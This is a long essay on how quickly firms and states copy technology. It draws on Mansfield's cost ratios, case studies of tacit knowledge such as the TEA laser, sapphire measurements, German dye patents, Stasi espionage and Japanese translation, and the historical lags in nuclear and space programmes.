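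Secrecy apparently became much more important between the 1983 and 1994 surveys. Among the 33 industries that both surveys defined identically, secrecy ranked first or second for protecting products in none in 1983 and in 24 in 1994. Cohen and colleagues compared rankings rather than scores because the surveys used different scales. They did not know what had caused the change. The wording of their questions seems unlikely to have produced it, because Japanese managers who answered the same questions rated secrecy the least effective of the major methods.

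Secrecy was most useful for processes, because a firm can keep a process inside its factory but must sell its product to people who might take it apart. A rival may therefore know exactly what a product does long before it can make one at a competitive cost.

### Only some firms are able to copy

The average ratios apply to firms that were able to copy. In the 1987 survey, executives in the median industry thought only three to five firms could duplicate a major innovation and six to ten could duplicate a typical one. A firm new to the field would presumably have to pay to gain some experience first, and none of the ratios includes this cost.

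The same executives rated independent R&D as the most effective way to learn about a rival's technology. For products, it scored 5.0 out of 7, ahead of reverse engineering at 4.8, licensing at 4.6, hiring the innovator's R&D staff at 4.1 and reading patents at 4.0. One manager who helped test the questionnaire explained the high rating for independent R&D by saying that working out what a competitor has done can also benefit a firm's own research on other things.

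This fits the idea of absorptive capacity, which Cohen and Levinthal developed using data from the survey. The idea also fits Mansfield's report that countries that spend relatively heavily on R&D in an industry are relatively quick to start making new products in it, even when the innovation came from abroad. This correlation doesn't prove that R&D spending is the cause, since a country with a large and advanced industry has other reasons to move quickly.

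Conversations with the innovator's employees scored only 3.6 on average, but they mattered a lot in some industries. The economist Eric von Hippel found that process engineers at rival American steel minimills, which make steel mainly from scrap, regularly traded proprietary know-how through informal networks. Such trades favour firms with something to offer in return, so they too depend on a firm's earlier work.

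Copying is not free even when the innovator wants to help. Teece (1977), in *Technology transfer by multinational firms*, studied transfers of manufacturing technology between plants in different countries and measured their cost as the value of the resources needed to make them succeed. A drawing or a licence costs little to send, so this measure captures the effort of making the technology work at the receiving plant. That effort may vary, since the Japanese firms Mansfield studied saved far more than the American ones by using outside technology.

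A firm can also pay to finish sooner. Teece (2008), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, used data on twenty foreign manufacturing projects using American technology and estimated that shorter schedules meant higher costs. Mansfield's averages reflect the pace the copiers chose. A rival that considered the inventor's lead dangerous, and had the money, might spend more than 65 per cent of the inventor's cost to finish in less than 70 per cent of the time.

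### Do the old figures still hold?

Competitors began entering new product markets much sooner over the course of the twentieth century. In *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, Agarwal and Gort (2001) examined 46 major product innovations in the United States and measured the time from each product's commercial introduction to when later competitors began to enter the market. This averaged almost 33 years around 1900 and 3.4 years for innovations introduced between 1967 and 1986.

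They attributed most of the fall to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, which reduced the first maker's cost advantage. Growing markets also helped. The interval reflects more than difficulty, because firms enter only when they expect to make money, as with synthetic ammonia in the United States. Each period's average must also rest on few cases, since the 46 products are spread over a century, but a fall of almost 90 per cent is too large to dismiss.

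Technology also began to cross borders sooner. In the 1960s, about 27 per cent of the technologies that American multinationals transferred to subsidiaries in developed countries were less than five years old. Between 1969 and 1978, the share was about 75 per cent. Once a firm makes a new product in several countries, more people outside its home country know how to make it.

Mansfield's cost ratios are more than forty years old, and the 65 per cent figure may have changed since. The internet has made papers and patents much easier to find, and contract manufacturers can supply factory capacity that a copier would once have had to build. These changes should make copying cheaper. Greater secrecy and more complex products should make it more expensive, and the 1994 survey found that secrecy was already spreading. The size of the net effect is unclear and could easily differ between industries.

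The wide spread in the ratios is probably a safer guide than their average. Even within four industries, copying could cost less than 40 per cent as much as the original or just as much, depending on the product and on what the copier already knew. None of the four was software, where a copier needs no factory and can reproduce a finished program for almost nothing if it gets the files. An AI company that wants to train its own equivalent of a rival's model still has to pay for the computation. Knowing how the rival did it may reduce that cost but will not remove it, as with the tooling in Mansfield's accounts.

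## What does a copier lack who has only the documents?

Mansfield's averages do not show how much copiers gained from documents and how much from the product or the people who had worked on it. Other researchers have found cases that come closer to separating these sources. Some copiers had the papers but could not talk to the people who wrote them, and Prussia took in thousands of craftsmen whose skills were mostly unwritten. In most of these cases, the documents left out something the copier needed and eventually learned from someone or worked out.

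### A laser that nobody could build from papers

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new gas laser it had kept secret for two years. Physicists wanted to run gas lasers at higher pressure to get more power, but an electric discharge through dense gas tends to turn into a spark. The Canadians used pulses too short for a spark to form and sent them across the tube rather than along it, which kept the voltage manageable. They called the device the transversely excited atmospheric pressure laser, or TEA laser. The equipment cost £500 to £2,000, and someone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days.

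By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built a TEA laser or were trying to. The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed their members for *The TEA Set* (1974) and also visited the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain.

Several people he spoke to had tried to build a TEA laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, but none had got one to work. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Knowing someone who only knew about the laser did not help. In two cases, people described failing to learn from an intermediary who had all the details but had never built one.

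Scientists left some things out of their papers on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove that its authors got a result, but never enough for anyone else to reproduce it. Hosts often answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, which protected their secrets well because the visitors did not know what to ask.

The builders also did not fully understand their own lasers. One had four conflicting theories of how the more advanced version worked. Another scientist realized only because of his earlier experience that a colleague's laser depended on its transformer's inductance, which people then thought insignificant. One British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work, had no idea why, and gave up.

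The laboratory that supplied the design sent equations for the electrodes' curved shape and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One British laboratory found this impossible. But less precise electrodes worked for another British laboratory, which filed the shapes roughly from templates, and for an American one, which used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins thought that co-operation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

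This does not prove that documents could never have been enough. Collins accepted that a laboratory might reinvent the device, and one British and one French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building the advanced version. The literature also improved. One later article gave scale drawings, instructions for making a special tool and manufacturers' part numbers, though an American group that set out to follow it began by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances. Collins also acknowledged that he had chosen a case favourable to his argument, since the field was new and few physicists had picked up its skills during their training. The delay was also fairly short, as most of the British groups had first heard of the laser only eighteen months earlier.

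### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

Western physicists took much longer to match a Russian result on sapphire. A group at Moscow State University, led by Vladimir Braginsky, had reported for about 20 years that sapphire crystals go on vibrating for an exceptionally long time. Physicists measure this with the quality factor, Q. If a crystal vibrates at frequency f, its vibration shrinks to about 37 per cent of its starting size after a time

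t = Q / (πf)

The Russians reported a Q of up to 4 × 10⁸. At 40,000 vibrations a second, roughly the frequency of their small samples, that means a ringing time of 53 minutes. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the measurement because they wanted sapphire for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. Until 1999, nobody outside Moscow measured a Q above about 5 × 10⁷, which at the same frequency is a ringing time of under seven minutes.

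*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2000) describes how the Glasgow group finally measured a high Q in sapphire. Members of the group spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Chekhov then worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high Q. The group spent three more weeks on a crystal Chekhov had left, trying twenty kinds of suspension, but reached only about 2 × 10⁷. Chekhov then checked his notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had said. He returned with another in 1999, and in mid-June, after a week of very long days, he and the group measured a Q above 10⁸. By September a member of the group had repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

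In the experiment, the crystal hangs in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber. The experimenter sets it vibrating and times the decay. Any energy that leaks into the thread or its clamp makes Q look too low, so an experimenter with poor technique gets a low number and can't tell from it what went wrong.

The Glasgow group learned patience, above all, from watching Chekhov. They had tended to believe a low reading if it came up several times in a morning, whereas he would make tiny adjustments for days before he accepted one. He also pumped the chamber out for half as long as they did, because a rougher vacuum was good enough for everything except the final measurement. He hung the crystal from a very short thread, and used fine Chinese silk where they had used steel piano wire. The silk needed a trace of grease, so he sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his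 ear. The Glasgow physicists adopted the ear method and found that it worked only for those with the right type of skin.

Most of these tips take only a sentence to state, and a 1985 book by Braginsky's group already contained two of them. It recommended a film of fat, such as pork fat, and one of its diagrams showed a very short thread. But a reader could easily have taken the diagram as schematic, and the exact amount of grease needed can't be put into words. One Glasgow experimenter judged it by the look of the faint band that a greased thread left on the crystal.

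Collins attributes only part of the delay to missing know-how. Some Western scientists doubted the Russian results or suspected that the Russians had special crystals, and contact between the two sides had been weak because of the Cold War. Western groups had presumably not been trying for the whole 20 years. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had repeated the result independently, using tungsten wire instead of silk.

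### What kinds of knowledge do papers leave out?

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in the 1950s and later summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". Cyclists keep their balance by steering into a fall, but few of them know this, and reading it does not teach anyone to ride. Polanyi thought that all knowledge, including the most formal science, depends on such skills. Collins illustrates the point with algebra. A teacher can dictate the rules for solving an equation, but the pupil must already know that x means the same in chalk as in ink, and no list of such understandings would be complete.

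This claim is about knowledge that nobody could write down, but many of the details that delayed the laser builders could have been written down and were not. A copier needs to know the difference. In a 2010 book, Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. Pinch (2013), in *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, calls that book arguably the fullest statement of Collins's view.

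Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but have not, because they want to keep it secret, do not realise that anyone needs it or have not noticed it themselves. Chekhov's short thread is an example. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like a cyclist's balance, and people acquire it by practising even when someone can explain it. Collins and Evans, in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, describe it as the knowledge needed to build or handle experimental equipment. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community and changes with it. Speaking a language in a way that native speakers accept requires it, and so does cycling through city traffic, because the rider has to know how local drivers behave and what they expect.

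Relational knowledge is the easiest for a copier to get, since a frank letter or a talkative employee may be enough. Somatic knowledge takes practice. Collective knowledge takes long immersion, and a copier from a very different background may not notice that it is missing. The Glasgow physicists had no trouble with collective knowledge because, according to Collins, they and the physicists in Moscow already shared the same broad language of science.

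### German patents without German chemists

Laboratory studies cover a few dozen people, but the First World War produced a much larger test. American chemical firms gained the right to use German patents but had little access to German chemists. German firms had received 70 per cent of the American patents granted for synthetic organic compounds between 1900 and 1910. After Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917, the government confiscated more than 4,500 enemy-owned chemical patents. Between 1919 and 1926 it licensed 727 of these to 326 American firms through the Chemical Foundation.

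Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, collected accounts of attempts to make products from patents. When DuPont entered the dye business, its first batches of indigo came out green. Besides the patents, it had an agreement with a British firm that had bought a confiscated German plant, but it still succeeded only after years of experiment. The Winthrop Chemical Company acquired the German firm Bayer's production machinery as well as its patents. It could not work out how to make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell, because the authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors and nobody else could run the machines. During a court case in 1923, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried to make a gout drug from a German patent and failed.

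Copiers also lacked knowledge that could have been written down, because some German firms had deliberately kept their patents vague, as BASF did about its ammonia catalyst.

To measure the effect on the whole industry, Moser and Voena compared 336 narrow fields of chemistry in which American firms had taken at least one licence with about 6,900 fields in which they had taken none. They counted the patents that American inventors received in each field from 1875 to 1939. After the war, the licensed fields gained about 20 per cent more of these patents than the others.

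The gain first became statistically clear in patents granted in 1927 and reached full strength in those granted in the early 1930s. The patent office took two or three years to grant a patent, so inventors must have applied for the later ones in about 1928 or 1929, six to nine years after the government had issued most of the licences.

American firms chose which patents to license and may have picked fields where they expected to do well anyway. If that explained the result, other foreign inventors should have become more active in the same fields. Moser and Voena checked French inventors, who could not get the licences, and found no such increase. They also found that DuPont's later patenting rose about four times as much with a licence it held itself as with one held by another firm. They warn that this comparison does not prove cause and effect, but it fits the idea that firms learned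 mainly by making the products.

The six to nine years probably overstate how long copying took. An inventor has to go beyond the original to get a new patent, so a firm could have been making a German dye well before it patented anything. Some delays also had nothing to do with know-how. In the recession of 1920, for example, DuPont cut its dye research staff from 565 to 217 within about six months. The study also does not isolate the value of written information, because German patents were public and American chemists could read them before the war, while the licences added only permission to use the inventions.

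### Twenty years of stolen secrets

East Germany took industrial information from West Germany without permission. Its security service, the Stasi, ran informants in West German companies, universities and government offices, and officials passed what the informants sent to East German industry. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used Stasi records to test whether East German industries that received more information from 1970 to 1989 caught up more with their West German counterparts. They measured this by total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it.

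The industries did catch up more. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that, without the spying, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. Most of the benefit came from relatively few high-quality pieces of information, and it was largest in industries that were already close to the West German level. This is what we would expect from absorptive capacity, since an industry that can nearly make something needs less information to do so.

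ITIF (2020), an American technology think tank, reports from an earlier version of the study that the spying also returned more than 500 times its cost. But it left most of the productivity gap in place. By the same account, West German productivity was still 3.6 times East Germany's at the end. If the two studies' figures refer to the same measure, two decades of theft raised East German productivity from about 24 to 28 per cent of the West German level.

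Missing know-how was surely not the only reason the gap stayed so wide, since a planned economy had many other problems. The spying may even have worsened the shortage of know-how. As The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) notes, it crowded out East Germany's own research, where its engineers would have learned to understand what the spies sent. The 13.3 per cent is a total for the whole period, so it does not show how soon a typical secret brought a benefit.

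### Craftsmen without documents

In 1685 Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism in France, and about 200,000 Huguenots (French Protestants) fled abroad. Between 16,000 and 20,000 went to Brandenburg-Prussia, a poor country of about 1.5 million people still recovering from the Thirty Years' War. Many arrived with almost nothing except their trades. A list from 1751 names 46 occupations that they introduced, mostly in textiles, and one refugee brought a secret method of dyeing cloth.

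Hornung (2014), in *Immigration and the Diffusion of Technology*, tested whether the Huguenots' skills had lasted. He matched lists of the refugees in each town in 1700 with a Prussian survey of 750 textile workshops in 1802, and compared workshops that used similar amounts of labour, looms and materials. Each additional percentage point of Huguenots in a town's population in 1700 was associated with about 1.5 per cent higher output from the same inputs a century later. Huguenots made up 5.8 per cent of the average host town, so its workshops would have produced about 9 per cent more from the same inputs than those in a town that had taken none.

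Prussian officials steered many of the refugees to towns that had lost many people to war and plague. This helped Hornung check whether the result arose because refugees had settled in towns where textiles would have done well anyway. Hornung repeated the analysis using only the differences in settlement that wartime population losses could explain, and again found a substantial effect.

Nobody who arrived in 1685 was still working in 1802, so the skills must have passed to other people, most likely through apprenticeship. When Huguenots asked the state for money to set up a workshop, many of the contracts required them to train local apprentices. But the early results were poor. Many of the subsidised workshops made luxuries that few Prussians could afford, and they often closed once the subsidies ran out. Language, religion and separate Huguenot communities also slowed the spread of skills.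 Hornung measured productivity only in 1802, so we can't tell from his study when the towns began to benefit.

The Huguenots also brought new equipment, such as a knitting machine for stockings, and a new way of organising work in larger workshops, so the 9 per cent includes more than manual skill. But very little technical knowledge was in print at the time, so almost all of it must have travelled with people.

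### Is tacit knowledge just expensive to write down?

In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000), the economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray argued that people use the word "tacit" far too freely. They claimed that most knowledge called tacit is unwritten because writing it down would cost more than it is worth. Someone has to invent a vocabulary, produce the manual and train people to read it. If the cost falls, or enough people want the knowledge, somebody will write it down. They added that a group may seem to an observer to work without written rules because its members learned the manual long ago and no longer open it.

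Collins's own evidence gives them considerable support. The Glasgow group could have learned from a page of advice to use silk, shorten the thread and keep trying for days. Collins suggested that papers report how many attempts an experiment took, so that readers would know how long to persist. Firms can also build know-how into a product. Within a few years of the announcement, companies were selling TEA lasers, and one British laboratory that had failed to build its own bought one.

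The argument is weaker where experts are unaware of some of what they know. The laser builders could not have written down that the transformer's inductance mattered, however much they were paid, because they had not realised it. Cowan, David and Foray could reply that finding out is part of the cost of writing it down. But a copier would then have to do that research or wait for it, which is much the same problem Collins describes.

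Japan provides the best evidence of what documents can do. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, searched library catalogues for technical books in 33 languages. In 1870, 84 per cent of these books were in English, French, German or Italian. Someone who read only Arabic had 71, and Japanese readers were little better off. One early Japanese mill builder had to wait a year for an English book on cotton spinning to be translated into Dutch, which he could read.

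The Japanese government tried to change this by founding an Institute of Barbarian Books in the 1850s to compile English–Japanese dictionaries. Japanese had no words for things like the telegraph, and translators needed to agree on new ones. The first dictionary appeared in 1862 and a much larger one in 1871. Libraries held eight translated Western technical books published before 1860, and 608 by 1900. By 1890 only English and French had more technical books than Japanese. About three-quarters of the translators whom Juhász and colleagues could identify worked for the government.

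Manufactured goods made up about a quarter of Japan's exports from 1868 to 1883. The share then climbed steeply until 1896 and settled at around 60 per cent. To find out whether the books had contributed, Juhász and colleagues estimated how useful British technology was to each industry. They compared the wording of English manuals for that industry with summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852, using a standard measure called cosine similarity:

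similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are lists of numbers that represent the words in the two sets of texts. The more vocabulary the texts share, the closer the result is to 1. The result was high for textiles and low for charcoal.

If reading about British technology helped, high-scoring industries should have grown faster, but only in places where people could read about it. The growth rates fit this prediction. Between 1880 and 1910, a Japanese industry whose score was one standard deviation higher saw its exports grow about 12 percentage points a year faster and its productivity 1.2 points a year faster. The effect was similar but smaller in regions that spoke English, French, German or Italian, and the other regions showed none on average. In Japan, the pattern appeared only after 1890, about 20 years after the large dictionary came out and a few years after the supply of technical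 books had caught up with the West's.

Japan did not rely on those books alone, however. The government sent students abroad, made elementary schooling compulsory in 1872, and hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers, who supplied 9,506 person-years of work. One purchasing agent said that Japan should bring back "a live machine", meaning an instructor, along with each dead one. The hiring had peaked by 1875, but manufactured exports did not take off until the mid-1880s, which suggests that instructors alone were not enough. Their pupils may have needed ten years to reach positions where they could use what they had learned, though, so the timing does not show how much of the export growth was due to the books. Juhász and colleagues describe written knowledge as necessary but not sufficient.

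The technology was also at least a generation old, and it was for sale. Large Japanese cotton mills trained workers with translated catalogues and instructions from Platt Brothers, a British maker of textile machinery. Someone who buys a spinning machine with its instructions has much less to work out than someone who must design a plant from a patent.

### What determines the length of the delay?

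Collins showed that able scientists can fail even when they have every relevant paper. Juhász and colleagues have good evidence that an economy can grow faster once its people can read the manuals. These findings are compatible if documents shorten the search for a working method but leave some details for the copier to find by asking someone or by trial and error.

A simple formula shows what the trial and error depends on. If the copier needs n trials, each takes d days, and it can run k of them at once, then:

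delay in days = n × d / k

Good documents and experienced people reduce the number of trials needed (n), better equipment shortens each trial (d), and money allows more trials to run at once (k). BASF's search for an ammonia catalyst took more than 6,500 tests. If each test had taken a day, which may not have been the case, one apparatus would have needed almost 18 years and thirty would have needed about seven months. Money can therefore make up for much missing know-how if the trials can run side by side.

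The formula assumes that the copier can tell whether a trial has brought it closer. A laser either works or does not, and a group that had built one could copy it within days. A low Q in the sapphire experiment was harder to interpret, because it might come from the clamp, the grease or the crystal itself, and Glasgow spent three weeks on a crystal that could not have produced the right result. Trials can also be too expensive or too conspicuous to repeat often, as with nuclear weapons. DuPont had a different difficulty, because it had to learn a whole family of dyes at once, each of which could go wrong in its own ways.

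Studies of copying can also understate the delays if they leave out copiers who gave up. Collins excluded the British group that abandoned its laser from his seven laboratories because it had entered the field too recently. In the cases that researchers have followed to the end, missing know-how usually delayed the copier, by months for the laser and years for dyes, but rarely prevented a determined copier from succeeding.

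## How quickly have states copied nuclear weapons and other strategic technologies?

In August 1949, four years after the first American test, the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb that its designers had copied from a stolen description of the American one. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960, China in 1964, India in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Israel and South Africa built weapons without announcing a test.

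These lags range from four to 61 years, largely because the states started at very different times. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* gives approximate dates for most of the projects, and the table uses them to split each lag into the years before a state started and the years its project then took.

| State | Start | First test or weapon | Years from 1945 to start | Years from start to bomb | Replication lag |
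|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | – | 3 | – |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| Israel | about 1957 | about 1968 | 12 | 11 | 23 |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 19 | 10 | 29 |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 26 | 8 | 34 |

The Israeli dates are uncertain. Once France started, it took no longer than Britain, but its lag was twice as long as Britain's, partly because of political opposition at home.

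The firms Mansfield studied copied products in about 70 per cent of the time the innovator had taken, whereas every state in the table took longer than the United States. The United States had paid for several kinds of plant at once to save time. The later states knew more, but most had less money and some were in less of a hurry, so their longer times do not mean that the bomb was harder to copy than to invent.

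### Races between two leaders

The philosopher Nick Bostrom collected dates for the atomic bomb and five other technologies that both superpowers considered strategically important.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
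| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

Bostrom concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of such projects. Some of the figures depend heavily on the choice of milestone. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion in 1953, but the 36-month lag is measured to a more advanced test in 1955. The missile dates are for entry into service, but the Soviet Union flew its missile in 1957, well before the Americans flew theirs over its full range. The first American in space made only a short suborbital flight, in May 1961, and the United States first put a person into orbit ten months after the Soviet Union did.

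The three shortest lags are also weak evidence of how quickly states copy. Both countries had been working on rockets for years before either launched a satellite, so in the formula from the section on firms (replication lag = s + rT), the second country's starting time s was well below zero. Two rivals who start together can finish within months of each other even if each would need a decade to copy the other from scratch. States that were not in the race took far longer, with China launching its first satellite in 1970 and its first person in 2003.

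### What the Soviet Union and Britain got from others

The Soviet and British bomb projects both set out to copy the design that the Americans tested in July 1945. They had different kinds of help, so comparing them can show roughly how much each kind mattered.

Soviet designers got most of their bomb design from espionage. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, passed Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb in June 1945. The Soviet designers were already working on their own design but decided a copy would be safer.

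They also had the Smyth Report, an official history of the American project that the United States government published in August 1945. It described in general terms how the Americans had produced uranium-235 and plutonium, but did not cover the design that Fuchs had handed over. According to MacKenzie, the two sources together made the Soviets confident enough to pursue fewer approaches in parallel than the Americans had.

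Even with the documents, the Soviet designers still had to do most of the laboratory work. Their leader, Yuli Khariton, recalled that they had to do all the same calculations and experiments, though he had an obvious reason to stress his own team's contribution. When he asked for 70 people to staff the first design centre, officials questioned the number, but he ended up needing many times more. Engineering caused more trouble than physics, and in 1948 an experienced mechanical engineer joined the project as Khariton's deputy.

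No Soviet scientist had worked on the American project, so the team had no personal experience of building a bomb. It also had to wait for an industry to produce the fissile material, in a country the war had devastated. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence from the American project. If that is right, espionage saved two or three years.

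Unlike the Soviet Union, Britain had its own scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. There were more than twenty, and some had held central roles. A 1946 American law ended the collaboration, and the British had left their written records behind, so they compiled a manual from memory. They hoped it would let them duplicate the bomb "without all the laborious Los Alamos work". Fuchs, whose spying had not yet been discovered, was especially helpful because he remembered so much.

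This hope was largely disappointed. The British could list the bomb's components clearly, but none of them had seen every part of the work, and they often knew what a finished component should be like without knowing how to make it. A 1944 plan had put the staff of Britain's whole atomic research establishment at under 400, but by early 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 people outside its industrial workforce, over 1,000 of them on weapons. The British also changed the design because of safety worries, so their bomb was not an exact copy.

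Britain took a year longer than the Soviet Union, despite having far better access to people who had done the work before. This was partly because Britain had fewer resources for producing the material and other parts of the British state were reluctant to release skilled staff, whereas Stalin's project had first claim on staff and resources.

The two histories do not show how long the bomb's design would have taken on its own. As MacKenzie acknowledges, both countries were building their plants while they designed the bomb, and nobody knows how soon either design team would have finished if it had been given the fissile material at the start.

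### Three physicists and a library

An American experiment in the 1960s tested the design work on its own. Officials in Washington worried about how many more countries might get the bomb, and wanted to know whether a few capable physicists with no access to secrets could design one. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) describes how the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, hired three young physicists with doctorates, chosen because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, where "n" stood for the number of the next country to get nuclear weapons.

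The physicists began in 1964 with the unclassified literature, much of which came from Atoms for Peace, an American programme that spread civilian nuclear technology abroad. When they wanted to test something, they described the test in writing and an intermediary passed it to anonymous weapons designers, who worked out what the result would have been. They worked part-time and submitted their design in 1967. A weapons designer eventually told them that it would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

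Nautilus concludes that the limiting factor was access to uranium or plutonium, rather than scientific know-how. The experiment supports this for design, but the three physicists did not have to produce material, manufacture parts or run an organisation. Nobody built the device, so the verdict on their design rests on expert judgement. When the physicists requested a test, people with years of experience gave them reliable answers, whereas a country working alone would have had to run the test itself. Each of their trials therefore took little effort and was easy to interpret, two properties discussed in the last section.

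Pakistan's case better shows what happens after the design stage. American officials have said that China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb that China had already tested. Pakistan still took several years to master an important part of it. MacKenzie cites one official who compared the design to a recipe, since having one doesn't guarantee success on the first attempt. These details may be wrong, because they come from officials and press reports about a secret programme.

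### Could people forget how to build the bomb?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that if building a bomb depends on tacit knowledge, that knowledge can be lost. If all design stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, they argued, a state that wanted the bomb again would have to do something closer to reinventing it than to following instructions.

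Their first piece of evidence was that the original physicists had badly underestimated the work. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, thought that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones might solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. The main ideas had been in place by early 1943, and much of the remaining work was engineering that the physicists had expected to be simple.

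MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that even the best computer models were approximations and that using them took judgement, which people acquired by working beside experienced colleagues and seeing their predictions tested. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, writes that turning an excellent astrophysicist into a good designer took about ten years, and that the United States had only about 50 such designers at the height of the Cold War. Many of the interviewees opposed a ban on nuclear testing, so they had an interest in stressing the need for judgement. But MacKenzie and Spinardi found that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgement, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists.

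The third kind of evidence was the record of copying. It included the Soviet and British cases as well as Livermore, which the United States set up in 1952 as a second weapons laboratory. Livermore's staff could read everything that Los Alamos had written, yet their first two tests, in 1953, failed. One explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. Their first successful test came in 1955. These failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the laboratory had deliberately tried something different from the Los Alamos designs.

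Other evidence counts against this argument. Apart from Livermore's, the first tests that MacKenzie covers all seem to have worked, which is surprising if the skill is so hard to acquire without a teacher. The hydrogen bomb also spread more easily than the argument suggests. The United States took seven years to get from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, while the Soviet Union took four, Britain five and China three. Only France took longer, at eight years. MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that tacit knowledge may matter less for this second step. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they also conceded that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly.

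A few years later the United States found that it had lost some of its own knowledge. Around 1989 it had stopped making a secret material, code-named Fogbank, that it used in a warhead for submarine missiles. It needed more Fogbank when it began refurbishing those warheads in the 2000s. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Trouble with Fogbank contributed to a delay of at least a year and $69 million in extra costs.

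According to Los Alamos's own account, the new Fogbank at first fell short even though its makers had followed the old process. Modern suppliers had removed an impurity from one of the ingredients, and the people who first made Fogbank had not known that the impurity mattered. Better records would have helped with much of the problem, but not with this part, because nobody could have recorded it. An organisation with plenty of money, some surviving documents and old samples to compare still recovered the process within a few years.

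Some of the knowledge that testing had supported also survived. *Repairing Credibility* (2012), by Benjamin Sims and Christopher Henke, describes how American laboratories adapted after the United States stopped nuclear tests in 1992, through a deliberate effort to rebuild confidence in their expertise around computer simulation and experiments without nuclear explosions. On this view, whether a skill survives depends partly on whether an institution finds new ways to exercise it and persuades others to trust the results. Forgetting is then slower and less certain than the retirement of experts alone would suggest, at least while the institution exists.

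Restarting weapons production after a break is still expensive. Time reported during the Biden administration that the United States was preparing to resume production after letting its skilled workforce shrink for three decades. The country had already spent about $5 billion overhauling facilities, and Los Alamos received $4.6 billion in a single year.

*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) takes the idea furthest, treating a weapons programme as a system of people, sites, suppliers, beliefs and institutions that has to be maintained and can break down. Yet Ritchie accepts that a disarmed state would probably succeed in rebuilding the bomb if it was determined to, whatever the time and cost. If so, losing knowledge would only delay rearmament. Dennis reached the same conclusion about new programmes that lack the knowledge.

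### Why did later projects take longer?

Nuclear projects became slower even as more of the relevant knowledge was published, which suggests that a lack of written knowledge was not the main obstacle. In *Botching the Bomb*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans (2012) examined the 17 projects that had begun with a clear commitment by a country's leaders to build a bomb. All seven that started before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average (6.7 by the dates in the table above). Among the ten that started later, he counted three successes, which took about 17 years on average, six failures and one undecided case, Iran.

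The difference in success rates is unlikely to be due to chance. If the six failures had been randomly distributed among the 16 projects with a known outcome, the probability of all six being in the later group would have been about 1%. The 17-year average is much less reliable, because it is based on three projects, and one of them, South Africa's, took about eight years by MacKenzie's dates.

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, Hymans attributes the slowdown mainly to management. He argues that building a bomb has become easier technically, but managing the project has not. Most early projects were in countries where officials could resist political interference in technical decisions, while most later ones were in countries where a leader could overrule or jail the scientists, and often did. The scientists then lost motivation and hid bad news.

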